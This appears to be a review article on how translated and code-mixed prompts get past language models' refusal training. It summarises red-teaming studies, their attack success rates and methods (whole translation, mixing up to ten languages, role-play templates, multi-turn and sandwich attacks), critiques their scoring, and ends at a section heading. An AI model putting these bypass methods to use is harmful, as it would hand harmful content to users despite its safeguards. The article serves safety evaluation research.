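# Code-mixed prompts and the safety of multilingual language models

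## Code-mixing, refusal training and earlier results with low-resource languages

Code-mixing, also known as code-switching, is the use of two or more languages within one sentence or message. Many bilingual people do this every day when they talk, and they also do it in text messages and on social media, so the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini receive a good deal of mixed text. Developers train these models to decline requests for harmful content, mostly with English examples. Since 2023, researchers have found that a model that declines a harmful request in English will sometimes answer it when it is written in another language or a mixture of languages. In the best-known early experiments, researchers translated the whole request, while in later ones they mixed languages within it.

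### Mixed sentences

A Hindi speaker might write to a colleague:

> Kal meri meeting hai, please mujhe reminder bhej dena.

It means "I have a meeting tomorrow, please send me a reminder." Three of the words are English, but the other words and the grammar are Hindi. The verb comes last in both clauses (*hai*, "is", and *bhej dena*, "send"), and *meri*, "my", is feminine because Hindi speakers treat "meeting" as a feminine noun. In a mixed sentence, linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language and the one that supplies the inserted words the embedded language.

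The sentence is also romanised, meaning its Hindi words are written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. In Devanagari it would begin कल मेरी meeting है. Romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, so the word for "no" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*. Language models read text as short chunks called tokens, and *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) points out that varied spellings make it harder to split words into useful tokens.

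A Romanian office worker might write:

> Am un meeting la trei, îmi trimiți link-ul?

In the Romanian-English version of "I have a meeting at three, will you send me the link?", Romanian is the matrix language, and even the English word *link* takes a Romanian ending, *-ul*, which means "the". Romanian already uses the Latin alphabet, so nothing needs to be romanised. *Morphological and syntactical aspects of Romanian/ English codeswitching* describes a general pattern in which word order follows Romanian and small grammatical words such as articles and prepositions tend to be Romanian, although the English words often lack the Romanian endings they would otherwise need. Bota, Cojocaru and Paraschiv (2025) add that the contact between the two languages is indirect and cultural, and that English has mostly affected Romanian vocabulary.

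Gupta and colleagues note that people often use "code-switching" and "code-mixing" interchangeably, but that strictly "code-switching" means alternating between sentences and "code-mixing" means blending within a clause. They also list constraints linguists have proposed on where a switch can occur. One forbids a switch between a root and its ending, so *link-ul* looks like an exception, unless "link" has become a Romanian word. Such details matter for the safety experiments because a program that swaps words by dictionary can easily produce sentences that no bilingual person would write, and a model's behaviour on those sentences may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

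### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of multilingual text, which teaches it to read and write many languages, some much better than others. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods that developers typically combine. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of acceptable responses, including polite refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful responses out of the model, and the developer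 uses what they find for further training or to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

Each of these methods needs people who can write or judge text, and most of that text is in English. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, report that the data for training on human preferences remain concentrated in a few high-resource languages, those with a lot of available text. The standard sets of harmful test requests are also in English. Cost is part of the reason. Anyanwu and colleagues found so few qualified Yoruba annotators that they corrected machine translations instead of translating their prompts from scratch. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, write that a model gains its many languages in the first stage of training, and that the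 safety training in the second stage does not keep up with them.

English training carries over to other languages to some extent. Models refuse most harmful requests in Italian or Chinese, as the figures below show. Dan and colleagues also describe work in which fine-tuning on a small toxic data set in one language weakened safety in others. This suggests that the parts of a model responsible for refusal are partly shared between languages, though it is unclear how far this sharing extends.

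*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) defines jailbreaking as bypassing a model's safety mechanisms so that it produces harmful responses. Many jailbreaks use an elaborate template that asks the model to play an amoral character, or they hide the request in a cipher. Translation can work without either, so a person can bypass the safety training unintentionally by asking in their own language. Deng and colleagues therefore treat this case separately from that of an attacker who combines another language with a jailbreak template. The distinction matters even more for code-mixing, because many people already write in mixed text.

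### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Two numbers recur in this research. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declines the request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the researchers count as having got past the safety training. Anyanwu and colleagues write them as

refusal rate = refused responses ÷ all responses

attack success rate = harmful responses ÷ all responses

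The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because some responses neither refuse the request nor supply harmful content. Suppose that a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model. The model refuses 60, supplies the harmful content for 15, and gives harmless general advice for 10. It misunderstands the other 15 and repeats the question or talks about something else. The refusal rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 15%. A researcher who counted every response other than a refusal as a success would report an attack success rate of 40% for the same responses.

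Anyanwu and colleagues also calculate the share of harmful responses among those that the model did not refuse, here 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. This share can rise while the attack success rate stays the same. A combined rate counts a request as successful if it works in any one of several languages, so adding languages can raise it but not lower it.

### Requests translated whole: the 2023 results

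Yong and colleagues, at Brown University, used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest public model, and translated the responses back into English. People labelled each response as a bypass if the model engaged with the request, a rejection if it declined, and unclear if the response was nonsense or fitted neither description. Only bypasses counted towards the attack success rate.

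The attack success rate was under 1% in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The headline figure of 79% is a combined rate for the four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who can try each request once in each language. The plain average of the four is about 35%. The combined rate was 22% for the middle group (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) and 11% for the high-resource group (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi). Comparing the three groups is fair because each had four tries, but comparing 79% with the English rate is less fair because English had only one. A popular role-play template in English succeeded 56% of the time, only slightly more often than a plain Zulu translation.

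The Hmong results show why the third label was necessary. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its responses were unclear, so the refusal rate alone would overstate the failure of its safeguards. In the unclear responses, the model would identify the language, translate the request into English, repeat phrases, or misread a word, for instance taking "script" to mean the text of a play. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether the translation or the model was at fault in these cases. They say that they show how translation gets past the safeguards but leave open why it does.

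Deng and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, published their results in the same month, October 2023. They began with a pilot of 15 requests in 30 languages, in which ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. Testers had written the 15 requests to be difficult, so these rates are high even for languages in which the safety training works well. For the main experiment they built MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages. Native speakers translated the requests, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The model judge, the language model that labels the responses, was GPT-4, chosen after its labels in the pilot had agreed closely with people's (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86). It labeled each response unsafe, safe or invalid. Refusals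 and harmless answers both counted as safe, so MultiJail yields no refusal rate.

ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of the English requests and to an average of 10.2% of the requests in other languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.0% and 6.0%. Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this conclusion depends heavily on Bengali, where the unsafe rate was 28.3%. The rates in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%), were about the same as in Vietnamese (7.9%), which the study classes as high-resource, and well below the rate in Thai (18.1%), which it classes as medium-resource. The pattern is more regular for GPT-4, which had higher unsafe rates in all three low-resource languages than in any of the others.

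The two teams happened to test the same version of GPT-4, and six languages appear in both studies.

| Language of the request | Harmful responses, Yong and colleagues | Harmful responses, Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

The two studies used different requests, translators and labelling, so their agreement is reassuring, though they differ on Thai. The resource categories vary more between the studies than the numbers do, because the two teams measured the available text in different ways. Bengali is mid-resource in one study and low-resource in the other, and Hindi is high-resource in one and medium-resource in the other.

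When Deng and colleagues put an English role-play template in front of the requests, the language of the requests mattered much less. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72% with English requests and 81% on average with the others, while GPT-4's rates were 28% and 41%. Translating the template as well lowered ChatGPT's average to 59%, with the largest fall in the low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model no longer understood the template well enough to follow it. Their results for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, point to a similar problem. It gave unsafe responses to only 1.3% of the Bengali requests, but 41% of its Bengali responses were invalid, so the low unsafe rate is not good evidence of safety.

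They also tried to make ChatGPT safer by fine-tuning it on 500 examples. They had ChatGPT write 50 of these, some with harmful requests and some with ordinary ones, and translate them into the nine languages. The average unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0% without the template, and from 81% to 60% with it. When they raised the share of harmful requests in the training data, the model became even safer but did worse on general tests of understanding.

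### Where this stands in 2026

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) repeated the translation test in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu (Zulu). It covered seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced. With a single translated request, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The differences between languages were not statistically significant. The sample was only the 47 requests with the best machine translations, so 17.4% is about eight responses.

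They conclude that plain translation has largely stopped working, and they compare their Kiswahili results with a rate of 83.5% in MultiJail. That is the wrong comparison because the 83.5% comes from runs with the role-play template. Without the template, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.9% in 2023, so this evidence shows little room for improvement. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 53% of the Zulu requests in 2023, and none of the seven later models came near that rate, though they were tested on different requests.

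The results differed for multi-turn conversations, in which an attacker approaches the harmful goal gradually through messages that look innocent individually. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 such conversations from a collection of attacks that had all succeeded in English, translated them by machine and sent them message by message. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant model, with harmful responses in 53% of conversations, and GPT-4o mini was the least, with 84%. Averaged over the models, the rate was highest in English at 73%, followed by Afrikaans at 69%, Kiswahili at 62%, isiZulu at 49% and isiXhosa at 46%, so most of the effect must come from the conversation itself. The models also gave the most unrelated and garbled responses in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

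In a second experiment, native speakers corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski take this as evidence that translation quality is the critical factor. This is hard to accept because English is included in both averages, and its rate rose from 72.7% to 88.1% with no translation involved. A person who can adapt is evidently a better attacker than a fixed script in any language. Only Afrikaans gained more than English, rising from 69.4% to 89.4%. The rates for isiZulu and isiXhosa rose by about 12 points each, and the rate for Kiswahili, which had a single tester, rose by 1 point.

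The size of the rise from 59.8% to 75.8% is also uncertain, because the two figures are averaged differently. The 59.8% weights the five languages equally, while the 75.8% evidently gives more weight to languages with more conversations, especially Afrikaans. With equal weights, the human figure is 72.1%. The scripted figures are consistent with an average over all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the native speakers tested only three models, which did not include Claude. The native speakers also decided for themselves when a conversation had become harmful. Individual skill made a large difference, with success rates among the three isiZulu testers ranging from 29% to 79%.

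The study by Anyanwu and colleagues uses single requests and, unlike the three studies above, separately scores whether the model understood. They adapted this score from earlier work on code-switched requests by Haneul Yoo, Yongjin Yang and Hwaran Lee. The study covers Yoruba, which has around 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo, and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English and whose speakers constantly mix it with English. Of the 400 harmful requests, 228 were new and dealt with Nigerian matters such as elections and relations between ethnic groups. Two native speakers per language judged whether each response was harmful and whether it showed understanding, and a third person settled disagreements. The results come from a sample of 120 responses for each model in each language.

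| Model | Refusal rate: English / Yoruba / Pidgin | Attack success rate: English / Yoruba / Pidgin | Understood: English / Yoruba / Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67% | 13 / 6 / 12% | 98 / 92 / 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37% | 18 / 41 / 23% | 50 / 72 / 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36% | 16 / 31 / 31% | 74 / 31 / 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27% | 13 / 1 / 28% | 99 / 8 / 87% |
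| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8% | 34 / 11 / 46% | 82 / 8 / 50% |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4% | 60 / 25 / 48% | 68 / 28 / 52% |

The paper's summary contrasts refusal rates of up to 69% in English with rates as low as 0% in Yoruba, but these figures come from different models. Gemini refused 69% of the requests in English and still refused 55% in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell the most, from 47% to 1%. Attack success rose in Yoruba for only two of the six models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 stopped refusing in Yoruba but produced almost nothing harmful, because it understood only 8% of the requests.

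Results differed for Pidgin, which is closer than Yoruba to code-mixed text. Every model except GPT-4o mini understood Pidgin better than Yoruba, and attack success was higher in Pidgin than in English for four of the six models. Refusals fell only a little in most cases. Llama 3.3 70B refused nearly as often in Pidgin as in English but gave twice as many harmful responses. The increase in attack success was concentrated in requests involving cultural stereotypes, where it rose from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin. For harmful instructions, attack success was 27% in both languages and refusal rates were identical, so Pidgin seems to have done little to help anyone obtain dangerous instructions from these models.

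The scores for understanding need careful interpretation. GPT-4o mini scores lower in English than in Yoruba, probably because a one-line refusal gives the annotators no sign that the model understood. Llama 3.1 8B has more harmful responses in Yoruba (11%) than responses that show understanding (8%). It sometimes repeated the request word for word, and a repeated insult may still count as harmful.

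### Two explanations

Researchers have applied two hypotheses from this work to code-mixed prompts. One is that safety training does not cover mixed text. The model can understand and answer the request, but it learned to refuse from examples that looked different. Yong and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, a term from Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. In Yoruba, GPT-4o mini understood 72% of requests, refused 1% and answered 41% harmfully, which fits this hypothesis well. Deng and colleagues' success with 500 training examples fits it too, since such a small set is unlikely to have taught ChatGPT any Bengali. For mixed text in particular, Gupta and colleagues suggest that spreading a request over several languages dilutes the words that trigger safeguards.

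The other hypothesis is that the model fails to understand mixed text, so it misses the harm in a request and often the request itself. Qwen3 in Yoruba and GPT-4 in Hmong had similar failures with fully translated prompts. If this hypothesis is right, attackers should get many misunderstandings and few useful answers, and a model could become more dangerous as its command of a language improves, unless its safety training improves too.

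Both hypotheses predict fewer refusals, so a refusal rate alone cannot distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires examining what the model writes when it does not refuse, and here mixed prompts differ from whole translations. The model can usually follow most of a sentence with an English or Hindi matrix and a few foreign words, so incomprehension is a less likely explanation. It becomes more likely again when one request mixes up to ten languages, as in the first large experiment on mixing.

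## Mixing up to ten languages in one request

The first systematic test of harmful requests with several languages inside one sentence came from South Korea in mid-2024. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, gave GPT-4o each of the 315 MultiJail requests in all ten languages and asked it to combine the ten versions into one sentence whose words switch between languages. A harmless question built in the same way might look like this:

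> How 可以 preparare cà phê بدون 우유?

An example request for how to make coffee without milk uses words from English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, in that order. The requests in the study contain 7.8 languages on average. English accounts for 20.9% of the tokens, and each of the other nine languages accounts for between 7.5% and 10.4%.

Hardly anyone mixes this many languages in one request. The mixed sentences of real bilingual people have a grammar, and the generated ones often do not, so Yoo and colleagues are too generous when they argue that doubts about quality matter less because code-switched text is incomplete by nature. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) report in *CSRT*, another version of the same paper, that they did not filter or correct GPT-4o's sentences. Some of the sample requests have lost part of their meaning. In one, the English request states that the writer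 intends self-harm, but the mixed version leaves this out. A model that fails to refuse the mixed version may be responding to a less alarming request.

GPT-4o also served as the model judge, giving each response three scores between 0 and 1. The attack success score measures how far the response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. The refusal score depends on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot assist with that". The comprehension score gives no credit to a response that is unrelated to the request, misreads it, or only repeats, translates or comments on it. The scores are independent, so a response that opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful content counts as both a refusal and a success. The rates in the paper seem to be averages of these scores, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's 15.43% in English would otherwise mean 48.6 of the 315 requests.

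To check GPT-4o's judging, one of the researchers scored 120 responses by hand (twelve mixed requests, each answered by ten models). The hand scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 90% for attack success, 86% for refusal and 93% for comprehension. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reached only 61% on attack success. The check covered only mixed requests, so it doesn't validate the English results below.

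### Results for six models

Yoo and colleagues tested ten models and give full results for six.

| Model | Attack success: English / mixed | Refusal: English / mixed | Comprehension: English / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43 / 29.52% | 98.84 / 52.73% | 94.16 / 65.40% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65 / 26.03% | 99.18 / 54.18% | 89.05 / 67.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 / 3.18% | 98.96 / 67.03% | 95.43 / 80.25% |
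| Llama 3 8B | 16.28 / 33.63% | 96.51 / 45.08% | 97.18 / 78.11% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45 / 46.74% | 94.37 / 52.11% | 90.16 / 85.14% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13 / 43.17% | 96.88 / 53.85% | 91.08 / 70.18% |

These models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments of 2026 are a better guide to those. The relation between the three scores may have lasted better than the rates.

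Mixing the languages reduced GPT-4o's refusals by about 45 per 100 requests. Its attack success rate rose by only about 12 points, while its comprehension fell by 22, so many of the requests it no longer refused got responses that missed the point. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, answered one request by listing translations of a phrase from it. For Qwen 1.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, comprehension fell by just 5 points and attack success rose by 26. It understood mixed requests best and gave harmful responses most often, which fits the hypothesis that safety training does not cover mixed text.

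Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal rate fell by 32 points, but its attack success rate rose by only 2 points, to 3.18%. It is also the only model in the table for which mixing was not the most effective method, as attack success was higher when the whole request was in Chinese (6.35%), Javanese (8.89%) or Korean (13.40%). Yoo and colleagues suspect contaminated training data. Most of the MultiJail requests come from red-teaming conversations that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had published and probably used to train Claude 3. Claude 3 Haiku and Opus also had low attack success rates on the mixed requests, at 9.04% and 3.21%. Contamination is a good explanation for the low English rate. It is less clear why it would protect Claude from a mixture of ten languages better than from plain Korean, unless the English words in the mixture were enough for the model to recognise the original request. Yoo and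 colleagues did not run a test with new requests, which could have settled this.

For the other five models, the English rates look too high. With the same English requests, Deng and colleagues found rates of 1% or less for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The refusal scores suggest that the difference comes from refusals that the judge still scored as harmful to some degree. GPT-4o's English responses average 99.18% for refusal, so responses without refusal wording can account for at most 0.8 points of its 13.65% English attack success rate. The rest must come from refusals. If only harmful responses without a refusal counted, GPT-4o's English rate would also be below 1%. Its mixed rate would probably fall too, but the published averages do not show by how much.

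### The 46.7% increase

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2025) still give the study's best-known number in the abstract of the ACL version of *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, where they write that mixed requests achieve "46.7% more attacks than standard attacks in English". The paper's table does not support this number. The six models average 14.2% in English and 30.4% with mixed requests, a rise of 16.2 percentage points, or 114% in relative terms. Even the smallest relative rise, GPT-4o's, is 91%.

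An average over all ten models might be lower, but it can't be calculated because the paper gives no English rates for Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and the two larger versions of Qwen 1.5. The appendix of Yoo and colleagues adds only Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, whose attack success more than doubled. The four missing models would need odd results to bring the average rise down to 46.7%. If they averaged 20% on the mixed requests, the lowest value marked on the axis of the paper's chart of model sizes, their English rates would have to average about 23%. That is higher than any English rate in the table and higher than their mixed rates. If their mixed rates were above 20%, their English rates would have to be higher still.

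The headline figure therefore cannot be derived as an increase from the published results, and it understates the increase they show. Dividing the English average by the mixed average gives 46.7%, so someone may have reversed the comparison. In that case, the correct statement is that English requests succeeded 46.7% as often as mixed ones. Another possible source is Qwen's attack success rate on mixed requests, which is 46.74%. Yoo and colleagues do not show how they calculated the figure.

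English is also the easiest baseline to beat. The same six models averaged 26.0% when requests were entirely in Javanese, so mixing up to ten languages added about 4 points compared with translating the whole request into one low-resource language.

The increase varied by type of request. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Yoo and colleagues found that attack success rose from 2% in English to 17% in mixed text for requests involving bias, from 0% to 8% for hate speech, and from an already higher 24% to 30% for non-violent crime. Anyanwu and colleagues found a similar pattern for Nigerian Pidgin.

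### Safety and understanding

A harmful request in ten languages tests comprehension as well as safety, so Yoo and colleagues also measured comprehension with harmless questions. They took 300 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as sociology and world religions and mixed them in the same way, with a slightly different set of ten languages. They scored comprehension by whether an answer addressed the question, even if the answer was wrong. GPT-4o scored 98.94% in English and 83.20% in mixed text. The average across the six models fell from 97.2% to 81.3%.

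So the models had trouble with this kind of text even when the request was harmless. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the loss of comprehension is greatest when the request is harmful. This is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, but Llama 3 8B lost 19 points in both cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen 1.5 7B lost slightly more on the harmless questions. The average loss was 18.5 points for harmful requests and 15.9 for harmless ones, a small difference given that the questions and some of the languages differed.

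The comprehension score also depends partly on refusal. The judge's instructions count a plain refusal as understanding, so a model can get full marks for refusing a request it barely understood. If it then stops refusing and asks what the user means, its score falls, even though it may have understood just as little before. The judge did not apply this rule consistently, since GPT-4o refused 99% of the English requests but scored only 89% for comprehension.

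Better evidence comes from comparing two sets of translations. The main experiment used MultiJail's human translations, while in a second version a language model translated the English request into the nine other languages before mixing them. With the machine translations, average comprehension rose from 74% to 85%, the average refusal rate rose from 54% to 62%, and attack success fell from 30.4% to 26.2%. Yoo and colleagues suppose that the machine translations use formal, direct words that models recognise easily, while the human ones contain slang. Clearer text thus seems to restore some of the protection that mixing removes, as one would expect if models sometimes miss the harm because they misunderstand the request.

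Misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation, though. With machine translations, GPT-4o scored 87% for comprehension, almost the same as in English, yet it refused only 67% of the requests, compared with 99% in English. The attack success rate was 23.5%, compared with 13.7% in English. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had published scores for individual responses, because the averages don't show whether the model understood the requests it didn't refuse.

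In each of three model families (Llama 3, Qwen 1.5, and Mistral with Mixtral), the larger models understood more of the mixed requests, refused more of them and gave fewer harmful responses. Yoo and colleagues call this a scaling law, which is a strong term for a pattern based on two or three sizes per family. The pattern does not hold between families. Among the small models, Qwen understood the most and was the least safe. Developers may also put more work into safety training for larger models, so size alone may not explain the results.

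### How many languages, and which ones

To find out whether more languages make a request more effective, Yoo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two, four, six, eight and ten languages. They used every possible combination, which makes 45 pairs, 210 sets of four, 210 sets of six, 45 sets of eight and one set of ten:

315 × (45 + 210 + 210 + 45 + 1) = 160,965 requests

Yoo and colleagues sent these prompts to GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of languages rose, and most often with all ten. Even two languages worked better than one, which they take to mean that ordinary bilingual users could easily get harmful responses by accident. But only 9 of the 45 pairs include English, and the others are pairs that few people mix, such as Thai and Swahili or Korean and Bengali. An average over all 45 is therefore a poor guide to how the models respond to a sentence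 in Hindi and English.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Multilingual Blending*, a study from the same summer. They selected 120 requests with plainly harmful intent, 20 in each of six categories, from MultiJail, AdvBench and a third collection. A program used Google Translate to translate each word into a language picked at random from a fixed set. It then translated the whole sentence back into English and kept the mixed version only if an automatic measure of similarity rated the meaning as close to the original. This check guards against the loss of meaning found in some of Yoo and colleagues' requests, though word-by-word translation ignores grammar. The table gives the share of unsafe responses from GPT-4o as each of three sets of languages grows by one language at a time.

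| Languages mixed | Dutch, French, then German, Italian, Russian, Spanish | English, Chinese, then Portuguese, Japanese, French, Luxembourgish | Vietnamese, Thai, then Hungarian, Finnish, Danish, Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 6.7% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 12.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 9.2% | 19.6% |
| 6 | 20.3% | 6.8% | 20.7% |

The rate peaks at five, four and three languages respectively. Song and colleagues conclude that about four is the most effective number, because models still recognise and refuse some requests in two languages and struggle to read requests in more than five. With more than five, GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the request into English instead of answering it. The peak is weak evidence, because with 120 requests, chance can easily move a rate of 20% by 3 or 4 points. Song and colleagues happened to test Dutch, French, German and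 Italian together in two experiments, and GPT-3.5's rate was 46.7% in one and 50.8% in the other. Adding a language changes which languages are in the mixture as well as how many, a problem that Yoo and colleagues avoided by averaging over all combinations.

Their own averages also have a weakness, because larger sets are more likely to include at least one low-resource language (53% of the pairs do, compared with all of the sets of eight). The rise could come partly from those languages and partly from the number of languages. In both studies, the rate rises when going from one language to a few, but there is little evidence that any particular number is best.

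The English and Chinese mixture is the entry in the table most relevant to people who mix languages in daily life. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 5 of the 120 requests in this mixture, compared with none in English and 4 in Chinese.

Both teams also found that languages with less training text made the mixture more effective. Yoo and colleagues took every set of six languages and gave each language a weight, from 0 for English to 3 for a low-resource language. The totals ranged from 7 to 15, and attack success rose with the total. However, every set with a total of 7 contains English and none with a total of 15 does, so English may account for some of the rise. Song and colleagues report success rates for GPT-4o of 13% to 20% with high-resource languages and 26% to 34% with languages they call extremely low-resource. Their labels are unreliable, since they count Swedish and Ukrainian as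 extremely low-resource but Luxembourgish as high-resource.

Song and colleagues' comparison of language families is more convincing. GPT-4o's rate was 8% to 18% when all four languages were Germanic, all Romance or all Slavic by their classification, and 27% to 31% when the languages came from different families. They suggest that related languages share enough vocabulary and grammar for the model to still recognise a harmful request.

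### Changing language between sentences

An earlier design mixes languages within a prompt but not within a sentence. In *Sandwich attack*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024) put a harmful question among harmless ones, each in a different language, and asked the model to answer them all. They tried this with 50 harmful questions. For Bard, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B combined, they report a success rate above 50% and safe responses 38% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, which they also tested, gave the fewest unsafe answers.

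These figures show what a persistent attacker can achieve, because Upadhayay and Behzadan adapted the prompts to each model until something worked. They changed the languages and the number of questions, and for some questions that Bard refused, they added false claims that the answer was legal. For Gemini Pro, they also set the safety controls to a minimum. It is impossible to tell how much the languages, the surrounding questions and the other changes each contributed to the 50%.

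Yoo and colleagues tested the same idea on the MultiJail requests without adapting it to individual models. Attack success averaged 28.0% over the six models in their table, compared with 30.4% for mixing within the sentence. Mixing within the sentence was more effective for five of the six models, by 1 to 8 percentage points, and less effective for Claude 3 Sonnet (3.2% against 7.3%). This ranking is less certain than the paper suggests, because answering several questions also gives a model more to do.

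Upadhayay and Behzadan made two observations that matter for interpreting all of these experiments. First, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 sometimes replaced the harmful question with another one and answered that. Llama 2 once explained how to generate electricity instead of how to build a nuclear weapon. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute this to safety training, but a model that had misread the question could give the same answer. Second, GPT-4 gave higher harm scores when it translated the responses into English before judging them. A model judge that reads mixed responses directly may therefore miss some of the harm. This problem affects the main experiment by Yoo and colleagues less because the models mostly replied in English.

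### Asking for a mixed answer

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further and told the model to reply in the same mixture of languages. Their paper, *Multilingual Blending*, as published in the Findings of NAACL, gives headline rates of 67.23% for GPT-3.5 and 40.34% for GPT-4o. Each is the model's highest rate among 53 combinations of languages, and each comes from a different combination. GPT-4o averaged a little over 22%. In a single language, its rate ranged from 0% in English to 5.8% in Greek and Filipino.

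In an appendix, Song and colleagues use three sets of four languages to separate the effect of mixing languages in the request from the effect of mixing them in the answer. The figures below are averages over the three sets.

| What the researchers mixed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Request only | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| Request and answer | 53.8% | 29.7% |

GPT-4o refused English requests as usual even when told to answer in several languages. When the request itself mixed languages, the same instruction more than doubled the attack success rate. More than half of the effect on GPT-4o therefore depends on an instruction that an ordinary bilingual user would have little reason to give. The middle row is the fair comparison with Yoo and colleagues, who mixed only the request. They tested the same version of GPT-4o and found that attack success rose by 12.4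 points, compared with a rise of 13.2 points over English here. The two studies used different requests, mixtures and scoring, so the close agreement is partly luck, but both suggest a moderate effect for this model.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study because it measures toxic language more than compliance with unsafe requests. Song and colleagues translated each response back into English and sent it to Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. They counted a response as unsafe if it scored above 0.3 on any of ten attributes, including profanity, threats and flirtation. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten readers would see the attribute in the text. Because the tool measures tone, polite and accurate instructions for a crime could pass as safe, while a harmless reply that repeats offensive words from the request could count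 as unsafe.

Song and colleagues did not score comprehension, but they read through responses and report that most were relevant to the request. They take this as evidence that the models understood. They also looked for signs of confusion in the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible first tokens of its response. Their measure is the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of token x and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain of the first token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For safe responses from GPT-4o, it was 0.37 in English and between 1.19 and 1.42 in the mixed condition. Song and colleagues interpret this as low confidence, which could make unsafe output more likely. But a model that has to answer in four languages can begin in any of them, so its first token would be harder to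 predict even for a question about the weather. They mention this larger choice of words themselves, and they did not measure the entropy for harmless mixed questions, which would have shown how much of the increase it explains.

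## Mixing English with Hindi and nine other languages

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to everyday mixing than the experiments with up to ten languages. It combined English with one other language at a time, following a linguistic theory of how bilingual people do this. The team, mostly at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and Microsoft, reports large increases in harmful responses from three small open models. It proposes that harmful words lose their influence on the model when the sentence around them is mixed. The team later published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), but the figures below come from the 2025 version.

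### How the requests were built

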